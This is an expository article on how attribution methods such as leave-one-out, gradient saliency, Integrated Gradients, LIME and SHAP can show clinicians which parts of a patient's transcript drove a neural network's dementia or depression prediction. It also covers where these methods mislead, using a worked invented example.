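# Showing clinicians which parts of a transcript drove a neural network's diagnosis: methods and limits

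## Diagnosis from recorded speech and the case for showing the evidence

Speech-based diagnosis uses a computer program to estimate from a recording whether the speaker has a disease. Much of the research concerns dementia, a progressive decline in mental function whose most common cause is Alzheimer's disease. Depression is another frequent target. Clinicians have long checked speech for signs of illness by asking patients to name objects or describe a picture and noting how they answer. Linguists have also studied patients' accounts of their seizures to help tell epilepsy from other attacks. A program could do some of this work with little more than a microphone. *A Systematic Review of NLP for Dementia* (Peled-Cohen and Reichart, 2024) surveys 242 papers that apply natural language processing (NLP), the computer analysis of text, to dementia. About 56% of those papers are on detecting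 the disease.

The signs of dementia in speech are often small. A patient who cannot find the word "pen" may say "the thing you write with". Peled-Cohen and Reichart also list repetition ("the... the..."), mid-sentence revision ("the woman, uh, mother") and overuse of pronouns, which can leave a listener unsure who "she" is. Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026) add pauses, hesitations and a narrower vocabulary in *Explainable and Generalisable LLM-based Cognitive Decline Detection with Spontaneous Speech*.

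No single sign in speech is enough for a diagnosis. Healthy people lose words too, and the voice changes with ordinary ageing after 60, which is one reason Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) combine sound with wording in *Toward Generalizable Cognitive Impairment Detection with Speech-Based Multimodal Large Language Models*. The signs also depend on the task. In *Detection of dementia on voice recordings using deep learning*, Xue, Karjadi and colleagues (2021) found that participants with dementia in the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running American community study, took about ten minutes over a picture-naming test that the others finished in six and a half. The groups' times did not differ significantly on the "Cookie Theft" picture, the task on which most dementia detectors are based.

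### From a recording to a probability

The Cookie Theft picture comes from the Boston Diagnostic Aphasia Examination, a standard language test. It shows a kitchen where a boy reaches for a cookie jar behind a woman's back. A patient is recorded describing the picture, saying something like "there's a young boy, uh, going in a cookie jar". Systems differ in what they do with the recording. *From Black-Box to Clinical Insight* (Haghbin, Rashidi and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly typical one, SpeechCARE.

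A speech recogniser first turns the sound into text. A second program splits the text into tokens, each a word or part of a word. Each token becomes a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a transformer, a neural network in which each layer recomputes every token's vector from a weighted mixture of all the others. The vector for "she" therefore comes to depend on whether the patient has mentioned a woman. After the last layer, the system keeps one vector as a summary of the whole transcript.

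Two other branches run beside the text. One passes the sound itself, in overlapping five-second windows, through a speech transformer. The other holds the patient's age as one of three bands. Each branch produces a score for each of three outcomes: healthy, mild cognitive impairment (a lesser decline that may precede Alzheimer's) and Alzheimer's disease. A small gating network sets a weight $w$ for each branch and each patient, and the system adds the weighted scores:

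$$z = w_{\text{text}}\,z_{\text{text}} + w_{\text{sound}}\,z_{\text{sound}} + w_{\text{age}}\,z_{\text{age}}$$

A last step, the softmax, turns the three totals into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Coloured words can explain only the text term in the sum. They don't show what the sound and the age band contributed, and Haghbin and colleagues list extending the method to sound as future work.

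Preprocessing removes some evidence before the transformer receives any input. The pipeline of Huang and colleagues removes silence and other non-speech segments before transcription and sound analysis, although long pauses are among the signs of dementia. Peled-Cohen and Reichart similarly warn that deleting repetitions and very common words, a routine step in cleaning text, can delete symptoms.

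Speech recognisers also make mistakes. *Depression Detection at the Point of Care* (2026), a study of 1,108 primary-care visits, reports a word error rate of 45.2% for its automatic transcripts, but notes that poor audio and placeholders in the manual transcripts probably inflate the figure. The evidence on whether such errors hurt diagnosis is mixed. Cui and colleagues cite earlier studies in which accuracy fell markedly with automatic transcripts. In *Do Multimodal Large Language Models Need Reasoning to Classify Dementia from Speech?* (2026), Wang, Rezaii and colleagues separated impaired from healthy speakers slightly better with automatic transcripts than with human ones, though the difference was well within the variation between their test runs. Whether or not the errors affect diagnosis, they matter to a clinician reading highlights, because a highlighted word may be one the patient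 never said.

### The recordings

Most of the English-language work on dementia uses data from one collection, the Pitt corpus. *Beyond surface form* (2025) reports that the University of Pittsburgh recorded it between 1983 and 1988. Its Cookie Theft portion contains 552 recordings, 309 from people with Alzheimer's disease and 243 from healthy controls. In *Cleaner Speech, Weaker Generalization*, Sun, Chandra and colleagues (2026) trace several later benchmarks to the same corpus, including ADReSS (156 speakers) and ADReSSo (237).

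Luz, Haider and colleagues (2020), in *Alzheimer's Dementia Recognition through Spontaneous Speech*, built the ADReSS dataset so that research groups could compare methods on equal terms. They balanced it for diagnosis, matched it for age and gender, and divided it into 108 training and 48 test speakers. The dataset is very small, with roughly 1.7 hours of speech for training and 0.9 for testing according to *CoSTA* (2026), a paper on generating artificial training speech. *The INESC-ID Multi-Modal System for the ADReSS 2020 Challenge* (2020) reports 17,127 words in the transcripts, or about 110 per speaker. The two groups also differ widely in cognition. In the training set, patients averaged 17.0 on the Mini-Mental State Examination, a 30-point test of cognition, and controls averaged 29.1. Telling these groups apart is easier than deciding whether a forgetful patient is in the first stage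 of a disease.

The PREPARE set comes from a US National Institute on Aging challenge and is larger and more varied. It covers 2,058 speakers of English, Spanish or Mandarin: 1,140 healthy, 268 with mild cognitive impairment and 650 with Alzheimer's disease. The clips last 30 seconds at most, so a patient has little time to ramble or lose track of what they were saying.

The usual benchmark for depression is DAIC-WOZ, a set of 189 interviews in which "Ellie", an animated interviewer controlled by a hidden person, asks the questions. Sessions run from 7 to 33 minutes, according to *Evaluating Large Language Models for Anxiety, Depression, and Stress Detection* (2025), and *EviDep* (2026) gives the total as roughly 50 hours. The labels come from the PHQ-8, a questionnaire that participants fill in themselves, scored from 0 to 24. *Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection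 in Dyads?* (2026) treats the task as screening because no clinician made a diagnosis; about 30% of the sessions it uses are labelled depressed. The transcripts include both speakers, as *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks* (2026) notes, so a model given the full text also receives Ellie's questions.

### What the scores measure

For the first results on ADReSS, Luz and colleagues computed 34 language measures from each transcript, such as utterance length and the proportions of different parts of speech, and fitted a simple linear classifier. Their published rates imply that it identified 15 of the 24 test patients and wrongly flagged 3 of the 24 controls.

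- Accuracy is the share of all speakers classed correctly: 36 of 48, or 75%.
- Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of patients whom the model detects: 15 of 24, or 62.5%.
- Specificity is the share of healthy people whom it clears: 21 of 24, or 87.5%.
- F1 combines sensitivity with precision, the share of flagged people who really are patients (here 15 of 18), as $2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall} / (\text{precision} + \text{recall})$, which gives 0.71. Macro-F1 averages the F1 of each class.
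- AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy person. Chance is 0.5, and the figure depends on no cut-off.

A clinician would care that this classifier missed nine patients in 24, which an accuracy of 75% does not reveal.

Current systems do better on the same kind of data. The table also includes *ADReasoner* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which trained a speech model to write out its reasoning along with a diagnosis. All figures are percentages.

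| System | Test recordings | Accuracy | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | ADReSS and ADReSSo merged | 92.4 | – | – |
| Wang and colleagues | ADReSS | 89.5 | – | 93.6 |
| Cui and colleagues | ADReSS and ADReSSo merged | 89.3 | – | 92.1 |
| Cui and colleagues | Beijing hospitals, four tasks, three classes | 50.7–63.8 | – | 67.3–77.0 |
| Liu and colleagues | Pitt | 81.1 | 80.7 | – |
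| Liu and colleagues | PROCESS-1 and PROCESS-2, average | 74.4 | 65.7 | – |
| Haghbin and colleagues | PREPARE, three classes | – | 72.1 | 86.8 |

The top rows deserve some caution. With 48 test speakers, one person changes accuracy by about two percentage points, which is the full margin between Wang and colleagues' best model and a simpler combination of a text and a speech network (89.5% against 87.5%). The 92.4% comes from merging two benchmarks. Huang and colleagues describe these as separate cohorts, but if both were drawn from Pitt, as Sun and colleagues report, some speakers may be in the training part of one and the test part of the other, which would inflate the accuracy.

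Scores are lower on recordings from outside Pitt. Liu and colleagues trained on Pitt and on artificial speech modelled on it, then tested on the two PROCESS sets. Healthy speakers make up more than four-fifths of those recordings, so a program that always answered "healthy" would reach an average accuracy of about 82%, above the 74.4% in the table. It would also miss every impaired speaker, so its macro-F1 would be low. Sun and colleagues tested on an independent set of 56 Cookie Theft recordings, the Lu corpus, with a best macro-F1 of 0.745. The Beijing recordings are harder still, because the model has to separate mild impairment from both health and dementia. Errors on this scale are one reason to have a person check the output. As of 2024, Peled-Cohen and Reichart knew of no language-based dementia classifier in real-world use.

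### A probability without reasons

A person checking a diagnosis has little to go on if the detector gives only a label or a probability. Liu and colleagues make this complaint about conventional detectors, which they call black boxes. A black-box model is one whose route from input to output a person cannot follow. A model can be a black box even if anyone can download it and print every number inside, because there are so many numbers. The detector in *CoSTA* represents every 20 milliseconds of sound as 1,024 numbers and recomputes them through 24 transformer layers. A 30-second clip therefore produces about 1.5 million numbers at each layer, none of them with a label such as "hesitation". The linear classifier of Luz and colleagues, by contrast, weights 34 named measures and adds them up, so a reader could redo the sum with a calculator.

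A global explanation of a black-box model describes what it relies on across many people, for example that a high ratio of pronouns to nouns tends to raise its estimate of dementia. A local explanation describes why the model produced a single output, such as a score of 0.8 for one transcript. Pronouns may matter a great deal on average but play no part in the result for a patient who used few of them. Haghbin and colleagues draw this contrast with earlier work by Iqbal and colleagues, who ranked language features by their importance over the whole ADReSS cohort. Such a ranking may help a researcher decide whether a model is sensible, but a doctor seeing a patient needs a local explanation.

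The proposal is to show clinicians the evidence by marking the transcript. A procedure separate from the model's prediction gives each token an attribution score, a number for how much that token raised or lowered the output for this patient, and a display colours the high-scoring words. This is a post hoc explanation because the scoring comes after training. Haghbin and colleagues use SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which estimates a token's contribution from how the output changes when parts of the text are altered. In one healthy speaker's description, their display highlighted "curtains" and "apron", which are precise words for things in the picture. In a patient's description, it highlighted "something" and "what's he getting down?", which are vague in a way a clinician would recognise.

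The case for showing clinicians which words drove a diagnosis rests on three claims, and each needs its own evidence. The most practical claim is that highlighting those words lets clinicians catch errors. If the highlight falls on a word that the speech recogniser got wrong, or on a question from the examiner, the clinician can discount the output. Cui and colleagues, whose system writes short explanations instead of highlighting words, also want something that clinicians can "assess and verify". Highlights help clinicians catch errors only if wrong outputs tend to come with highlights that look wrong, and if clinicians notice.

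Highlights should also help clinicians judge when to trust the output, so that they rely on it more when the evidence is good and less when it is poor. A display that raised confidence in every case would not do this, because it would also raise confidence in mistaken outputs. Wang and colleagues warn that misleading rationales in medical screening may contribute to misdiagnosis and delay treatment. They are referring to text written by language models, but misleading highlights could do the same harm.

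The third and most ambitious claim is that highlighting makes the clinician less dependent on a model nobody can inspect. A neurologist can judge the marked passage by her own training, and the diagnosis then rests on her reading of the patient's words. This works only if the passage contains enough to judge by and the unmarked text contains nothing that would change her mind. With a 30-second clip, she can check by reading the whole transcript. The Framingham recordings average 73 minutes, so the attribution scores would determine which parts of the transcript she reads.

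## What it means for a segment to be predictive

A segment of a transcript drove a diagnosis, or was *predictive* for that patient and model, if the model would have given a different output without it. We can apply this definition without looking inside the network, by comparing the model's output for the original transcript with its output for an altered copy.

The comparison is easiest in log-odds. If the model gives dementia a probability $p$, the log-odds are $\ln(p/(1-p))$, which is zero at 50%, positive above that and negative below. Write $f(x)$ for the log-odds that the model gives transcript $x$, and $x_{-s}$ for the copy without segment $s$. The effect of the segment is then

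$$\Delta_s = f(x) - f(x_{-s})$$

A positive effect means the segment raised the estimate of dementia, and a negative effect means it lowered it. Almost any edit changes a network's output at least slightly, so someone has to decide how large a difference must be to count.

A segment that is predictive for one model may not be for another. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, erased parts of a network's input to see what changed. With one common type of word vector, they found that a single number in the vector dominated almost every task. When they removed that number and retrained the network, a different number took over and performance did not drop. The first network had depended on a number that the task did not require. Two dementia detectors with equal accuracy could likewise depend on different words in the same transcript.

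### Symptoms, causes and typical passages

A predictive segment need not be a symptom. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde (2026), in *Behind the [MASK]*, trained a version of BERT, a widely used language model, to detect dementia from descriptions of the Cookie Theft picture, which shows a boy reaching for cookies. They averaged each word's attribution score over five training runs. The words that pushed hardest towards dementia included "something", a kind of vague wording familiar in dementia, but also "reach" and "cookies", which anyone describing the picture might use. "Uh" pushed slightly away from dementia, although hesitation is a recognised sign of it. These scores come from the network's gradients (how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input), and a removal method might rank the words differently. Conversely, a patient may struggle audibly for a word without the struggle changing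 the model's output.

A predictive segment is, by definition, a cause of the model's output, not of the disease. If a relative coached the patient to say "stool" instead of "the thing there", the model's estimate might fall, but the patient's disease would not improve. The definition closely follows an old idea in philosophy that a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) finds the idea in Hume, writing in 1748, and credits David Lewis with its best-known and most fully developed version.

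It is easy to confuse a predictive passage with one that is typical of patients. A passage is typical of patients if they often say it, even if other people do too. In Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde's figures, "uh" appears in about 41 of the 48 test transcripts, so at least about 17 of the 24 patients and 17 of the 24 controls must have said it, which makes it typical of both groups.

A word that patients use more often than other people do can still push a model's output away from a diagnosis. Karlekar, Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Detecting Linguistic Characteristics of Alzheimer's Dementia by Interpreting Neural Models*, classified single utterances from DementiaBank, the archive that holds the Pitt recordings. They labelled every utterance from a patient's interview "Alzheimer's", including those that sounded unaffected. Short utterances such as "okay" occurred in both groups but more often among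 patients. In Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde's model, "okay" pushed the output away from dementia more strongly than any other frequent word, although the size of the effect varied a lot between training runs. The two results do not conflict, since the models and the mix of tasks differ, but a clinician can't infer from how often each group says "okay" how the word affected one patient's score.

### What the definition leaves open

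The phrase "in its absence" hides three choices, and different choices can give the same passage different scores.

The first step is to decide what counts as a segment. Tokens give the finest detail, but a token may be only a piece of a word. When Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde repeated their analysis with a second method, the high-scoring items included the fragments "ing" and "tin". Tokens also break up symptoms that exist only as phrases. If a patient says "the thing you write with" instead of "pen", each word is ordinary, and the sign of trouble is the use of a whole phrase to replace one word. Using an utterance or a speaker's turn as the segment keeps the phrase whole but also highlights the harmless words around it. For sound, the natural unit is a window of a few seconds, which may start or end in the middle of a word.

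The next choice is what to put where the segment was. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, compare 26 explanation methods that all work by removing parts of the input, and the methods differ widely on this point. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that a segment's importance has no meaning until one names the replacement. For a vague phrase such as "the thing there", there are at least three options:

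- Delete it. The transcript gets shorter, and a short description may itself count as a sign of dementia. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) avoids deletion for this reason, because length carries information of its own.
- Put a neutral placeholder token in its place. The length stays the same, but the detector may never have met a placeholder in training.
- Substitute other words, such as "the stool". The score then measures the difference between vague and precise naming, which is probably closer to what a neurologist wants to know.

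Hase and colleagues use an extreme case to show what can go wrong with placeholders. Suppose someone trains a network to label single words as positive or negative, then explains a label by masking the word. The network now receives only the placeholder. It learned nothing about placeholders in training, so its output, and therefore the word's score, depends largely on accidents such as the random numbers it started from. They propose including heavily masked examples in training, which lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets. This helps someone building a new detector, but not someone explaining one already in use, because retraining produces a different model.

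Covert and colleagues favour replacing a removed segment with content that is plausible given the rest of the input. They argue that only this approach fits the standard axioms of probability, though they concede that it is hard to compute. Speech adds another difficulty, because if the rest of a patient's description is vague, the most plausible replacement for a vague phrase may be another vague phrase, and the score would then shrink towards zero.

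The last choice is which other segments to remove at the same time. The simplest option is to remove no others. *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (2018) describes this method, called *leave-one-out*, which removes one word at a time and records how far the model's confidence falls. Removing utterances instead of words, a transcript with 20 utterances needs only 20 extra runs of the model. Another option is to give the model a single utterance with everything else removed and compare the output with that for an empty transcript. Covert and colleagues point out that both methods neglect interactions between segments.

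### Two vague utterances

An invented example shows how much this can matter. A patient says three things about the Cookie Theft picture. Utterance A clearly describes the boy on the stool. B and C are both vague and refer to "the thing there". The table gives made-up model outputs for every combination of the three utterances.

| Utterances given to the model | Log-odds of dementia | Probability |
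|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.5 | 62% |
| B and C | 1.0 | 73% |
| A and C | 0.3 | 57% |
| A and B | 0.3 | 57% |
| A only | −1.5 | 18% |
| B only | 0.8 | 69% |
| C only | 0.8 | 69% |
| None | −1.0 | 27% |

Given the full transcript, the model assigns dementia a probability of 62%. Removing either segment B or segment C alone lowers this to 57%, a leave-one-out effect of only 0.2 in log-odds. Removing both lowers the log-odds by 2.0 and the probability to 18%. Each segment looks unimportant when removed alone because the other can substitute for it.

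The size of the overlap follows from the same numbers. When C is missing, B adds 1.8 to the log-odds; when C is present, B adds 0.2. The difference is the interaction between them:

$$f(ABC) - f(AB) - f(AC) + f(A) = 0.5 - 0.3 - 0.3 - 1.5 = -1.6$$

Two segments that each raise the log-odds are redundant if their interaction is negative, meaning that together they add less than the sum of what each adds without the other. Utterance A doesn't interact with either of them, so it lowers the log-odds by 0.5 whether or not they are present.

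A display built on leave-one-out scores would mislead a clinician here. It would colour A, the clear description, most strongly, as evidence against dementia, and leave B and C almost blank. The three scores add up to −0.1, although the whole transcript raised the log-odds by 1.5 compared with an empty one. Testing each utterance alone gives too high a total, 3.1, because B and C then get 1.8 each. Shapley values, which average a segment's effect over all combinations of the other segments, are one way to divide the 1.5 so that the parts add up.

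A near-zero score shows only that the output barely changes when that one segment is removed. People often take it to mean that the word played no part. *AISA* (2026), which applies leave-one-out to safety narratives from highway construction, describes such words as ones "the prediction did not depend on". But the prediction does depend on B and C, even though their scores are near zero.

Philosophers call this pattern overdetermination. If several assassins shoot a victim at the same moment, and any one bullet would have killed him, no single shot passes the test of "without it, he would have lived". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis thought such cases too unclear to count for or against a theory of causation. Designers of clinical displays can't easily ignore them, because a patient who has trouble finding words is likely to be vague more than once in the same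 transcript.

One fix is to apply the definition to groups of segments. Li and colleagues looked for the smallest set of words whose removal changes a model's decision. If the cut-off is 50%, that set here is B and C together, because removing A along with either of them leaves the model at 69%. A display could mark the pair as a unit. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom, 2026), a study of models that choose among written options, found that checking single words and pairs was enough for short inputs. Transcripts are longer, and a patient may make the same kind of vague remark five times, in which case removing any two would again change little. *Understanding Random Forests* (2014) reports the same dilution in a different type of model, where a variable's importance fell with each redundant copy added. Checking every combination soon becomes impossible, since twenty utterances have more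 than a million combinations, and 110 separate words, the average for an ADReSS transcript, have about $10^{33}$.

Another repair is to loosen the definition, so that a segment is predictive if removing it changes the output for at least one combination of the other segments. B now qualifies, because removing it changes the output once C is gone. A segment is then irrelevant only if removing it never changes the output, whichever other segments are present. This is a much stronger claim than a low leave-one-out score supports. But nearly every word will make some difference in some odd fragment of the transcript, so while the loose definition is useful for ruling segments out, a display also needs a measure of how much each one matters.

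### Cases that strain the definition

Some answers mean little without the question. In a depression interview, "not really" is a worrying reply to "Have you been sleeping well?" but a harmless one to "Did you have trouble parking?" Suppose neither the question nor the answer changes the log-odds alone, but together they raise them by 1.5. Removing either one then lowers the log-odds by 1.5, so the leave-one-out scores add up to 3.0, twice the true total. This kind of dependence overstates the effect of both parts, whereas redundancy understated the effects of B and C. It therefore makes sense to score the question and its answer as one unit.

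The examiner's question can be predictive only if the model receives it. Karlekar and colleagues gave their networks one utterance at a time, so nothing the examiner had just said could affect the result. In a sample they examined of healthy speakers' utterances that the model had misclassified, 63.7% were phrases like "she's drying dishes", which could have come from either group without the surrounding context.

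A small vocabulary causes a different problem, because the evidence is spread across the whole transcript. Suppose a patient describes the picture in 110 words, of which only 45 are different, so the ratio of different words to total words is 0.409. Deleting one of several uses of "thing" raises the ratio to 0.413, a change too small to affect most models' output. Deleting half the transcript is not a fair test either, because shorter texts contain less repetition and the remaining half would seem to have a richer vocabulary. A fair comparison would rewrite the whole description in more varied words at the same length. If the output then fell, the small vocabulary would be predictive, but the segment responsible would be the entire transcript, and a highlight would have to colour all of it. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde recommend altering transcripts in this targeted way, and suspect that their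 own model's evidence may not be well localised to single words. Cui and colleagues prompt their model for similarly broad judgements, such as whether a description is complete and coherent.

Completeness is harder to test because an omission leaves nothing to remove. If a patient never mentions the overflowing sink, a striking part of the scene, we can instead add "and the sink is overflowing" and see whether the estimate falls. Patients leave out countless things, so this test requires a list of what is worth adding. *Advancing Automated Spatio-Semantic Analysis in Picture Description Using Language Models* (2025) uses a standard list of 23 units of content for the Cookie Theft picture, but an open conversation about the patient's week has no such list. The added words also bring extra length, new vocabulary and correct grammar, any of which might lower the estimate regardless of the sink.

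Ordinary attribution scores do not show the effect of an omission, because they attach only to what is present. *What is Missing?* (2026), which studies networks for images, suggests looking for a suppressing feature in inputs that contain it. For dementia, that would mean scoring the transcripts of people who did mention the sink and checking whether the mention lowered their estimates. These scores are noisy, and a negative one does not prove that the network responds to the absence. Even a clear result would describe how the model generally behaves, and would leave open how much the omission affected this patient's estimate. Li, Sun and Nakamura (2026), in *NarraSpace*, address omissions more directly by linking the patient's words to named elements of the picture and measuring how much of the scene the description covers. Someone can then change the coverage value and see how the model's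 estimate responds, although the value still corresponds to no word in the transcript.

A long silence occupies a definite stretch of the recording, but testing its effect on the model is difficult because the result depends on what replaces it. One standard way to remove part of an input is to set it to zero, and in a sound file zeros are silence. Replacing an eight-second pause with eight seconds of zeros removes some background hum but leaves the pause intact, so the pause would score close to zero however strongly the model responded to it. Cutting the pause out joins the words on either side and shortens the recording. Trimming it to half a second is probably the best comparison, because it approximates a patient who answered promptly. Overlapping windows, such as the five-second ones in SpeechCARE, also create redundancy, because several windows contain parts of the same pause and removing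 one leaves the others. In a text-only system, the pause reaches the model only if the transcriber marked it. The pipeline of Huang and colleagues removes silence before the analysis, so no pause can be predictive there.

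## Scoring passages after the model has been trained

Leave-one-out scores miss symptoms that a patient repeats, and testing every combination of utterances takes too many runs of the model. Most researchers use one of four methods that fall between these extremes. Gradient saliency and Integrated Gradients compute gradients through the network, so they require access to its weights. LIME and SHAP only require running the model on altered transcripts.

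The invented patient with three utterances is a useful test case. The clear utterance, A, always lowers the log-odds of dementia by 0.5. The vague ones, B and C, raise them by 1.8 if only one is present and by 2.0 if both are. The task is to determine how much of the net rise of 1.5 each utterance accounts for.

### Gradient saliency

Training a neural network involves calculating how fast its error would change if each of its adjustable numbers changed slightly. These rates are called the gradient. The same method can calculate how fast the network's output changes with its input. In 2013, Simonyan and colleagues used it to map which parts of a picture mattered most to an image classifier.

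For a transcript, the input is a list of token vectors. Write $e_t$ for the vector of token $t$. The saliency of the token is

$$s_t = \left\lVert \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial e_t} \right\rVert$$

where $f(x)$ is again the model's log-odds for transcript $x$. The fraction is a list of rates, one for each number in $e_t$. The double bars turn the list into a single size by squaring the rates, adding them and taking the square root. A high score means that a slight change to the token's vector would shift the estimate a lot.

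One run of the model and one pass back through it score every token, so the method takes very little computation, and nobody has to choose a replacement for removed words. But the scores describe only the effect of slight changes. Suppose we could fade an utterance in gradually, from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully present), and the model responded to the total amount of vague speech, with the log-odds rising by 1.8 over the first unit and 0.2 over the second. With B and C both present, fading B slightly lowers the log-odds at a rate of only 0.2. Saliency therefore gives 0.5 to A and 0.2 each to B and C, the same mistake as in leave-one-out.

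The score also has no sign, so a saliency display would colour Utterance A like a symptom, and more strongly than the actual symptoms, even though it counts against dementia. Some researchers multiply each rate by the matching number in the token's vector and add up the products. This gives the score a sign, but it can also change the ranking.

Another choice is whether to take the gradient of the log-odds or of the probability $p$. The probability gradient equals the log-odds gradient multiplied by $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when $p = 0.5$ and about 0.01 when $p = 0.99$. Both gradients rank the words within a transcript the same way. But if a display used one colour scale for all patients, the probability gradient would leave the transcripts with the most confident diagnoses almost blank.

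### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced Integrated Gradients in 2017. Their method averages the gradient along a whole route instead of taking it at one point. The route starts from a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of evidence, such as a transcript made up entirely of placeholder tokens. It ends at the real transcript $x$. For a single number $x_i$ in the input, the score is

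$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $x'_i$ is the matching number in the baseline, and $\alpha$ is the position along the route, from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the transcript. A token's score is the sum of $\mathrm{IG}_i$ over all the numbers in its vector. Software approximates the integral with an average over evenly spaced points, usually a few dozen to a few hundred, and each point requires one run of the model and one backward pass.

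In the example, the route fades all three utterances in together. Over the first half, the total amount of vague speech is below one unit and the log-odds rise at a rate of 1.8 for each of B and C. Over the second half the rate is 0.2. The average is 1.0, so B and C get 1.0 each and A gets −0.5. These add up to 1.5, and they always will:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

This property, called completeness, lets the user check the scores. If they do not add up to the difference between the two outputs, the route needs more points.

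*MEMOR-E* (Smaili, Sadikoglu and Senanayake, 2026) mentions two other properties. *Sensitivity* means that if the input differs from the baseline in one feature and the output differs too, that feature gets a nonzero score. Gradient saliency lacks this property wherever the output has levelled off. *Implementation invariance* means that two networks with identical outputs for every input get identical scores, even if their internal wiring differs.

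The result depends heavily on the baseline. If the baseline already contained utterance B, B would score zero and C only 0.2, because the model would already have responded to most of the vagueness at the baseline. An all-zero baseline for sound hides long pauses, just as replacing them with zeros does, because $(x_i - x'_i)$ is close to zero during a pause.

Most points along the path don't correspond to any actual text. A vector halfway between "stool" and a placeholder, for example, doesn't represent a word, and the network never received it as input during training. The model may behave oddly at such points, and completeness doesn't reveal this because the scores add up correctly either way.

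### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in 2016. "Model-agnostic" means that the method treats the model as a sealed box. Vimbi, Shaffi and Mahmud (2024), in *Interpreting artificial intelligence models*, set out the procedure, which for a transcript goes as follows:

1. Make many copies of the transcript $x$ with random words removed. Describe each copy $z$ by a list $z'$ of ones and zeros that records which words are present.
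2. Run the model on every copy to get $f(z)$.
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance $D(x,z)$ from the original: $\pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$. The width $\sigma$ controls how quickly the weight falls.
4. Fit a simple model $g(z') = w_0 + \sum_i w_i z'_i$ to the outputs, where $w_0$ is a constant and $w_i$ is the score of word $i$.

The fit minimises the weighted error

$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x) = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2$$

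plus a penalty $\Omega(g)$ for complexity, which might limit the explanation to ten words. The method assumes that, for transcripts close to the original, the model's output is roughly a weighted sum over the words present. No weighted sum can match the invented patient exactly, because B and C overlap.

The width $\sigma$ affects how the misfit is distributed across the scores. With all eight combinations of the three utterances weighted equally, the fit gives A, B and C scores of −0.5, 1.0 and 1.0. If each removed utterance cuts a copy's weight to a quarter, B and C drop to 0.52 each. As the weighting narrows further, they approach 0.2, the leave-one-out score. None of these settings is wrong, but a clinician couldn't tell from the colours which one the designer had picked.

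LIME's scores can also vary between runs because each run draws a different sample of the possible copies, and a description with 45 different words has about 35 trillion of them. Drawing more copies reduces this variation, but computing time rises in proportion. Fixing the random seed makes the scores repeatable but no more accurate.

By default, the standard LIME software for text treats each distinct word as one feature and removes all its occurrences together. This helps when a patient says "thing" five times, because if only one were removed, the other four could make up for it. But it also gives every "uh" the same colour, whether the patient could not find a word or was only pausing for breath.

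### Shapley values and SHAP

In 2017 Lundberg and Lee presented SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The method adds utterances to an empty transcript one at a time and measures how much each changes the log-odds. That change can depend on the order, so the rule averages it over all possible orders. Three utterances can be added in six orders. B adds 1.8 in the three orders where it comes before C and 0.2 in the three where it comes after, so its average is 1.0. By the same reasoning C gets 1.0, and A gets −0.5 in every order.

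The formula that Vimbi and colleagues give collects the orders into groups:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F| - |S| - 1)!}{|F|!}\,\big(f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big)$$

$F$ is the set of all segments, $i$ is the segment to score, and $S$ runs over every combination of the others. Bars count the members of a set, and an exclamation mark is a factorial ($3! = 3 \times 2 \times 1$). The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the segments in $S$ come before $i$. For utterance B, this gives

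$$\phi_B = \tfrac{1}{3}(1.8) + \tfrac{1}{6}(1.8) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.2) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0.2) = 1.0$$

where the four terms add B to an empty transcript, to A, to C, and to A and C together.

| Method | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Gradient saliency (no sign) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | – |
| Integrated Gradients, empty baseline | −0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
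| LIME, equal weights | −0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| LIME, weight quartered for each removal | −0.5 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Shapley values | −0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

A display built on the Shapley values would colour the two vague utterances most strongly, which is probably what a neurologist would want to see. But the score of 1.0 is easy to misread. If a clinician replayed the recording and found that the speech recogniser had invented utterance B, subtracting B's score from the log-odds would lower the probability from 62% to 38%. Rerunning the model without B gives 57%, because C is still in the transcript. A Shapley value is a share of the total, so leave-one-out remains the right measure of what one correction would do.

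Shapley values are the only division that meets four conditions at once. The scores add up to the total; segments with the same effect in every combination get the same score; a segment that never changes the output gets zero; and if a model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, its scores are the sums of their scores. These conditions do not determine which output to divide. Using probabilities instead of log-odds, the example gives scores of −10.4, 22.9 and 22.9 percentage points, which add up to the rise from 27% to 62%. Percentage points may mean more to a clinician, but the same vague phrase would get a lower score in a patient whose probability was already near 100%.

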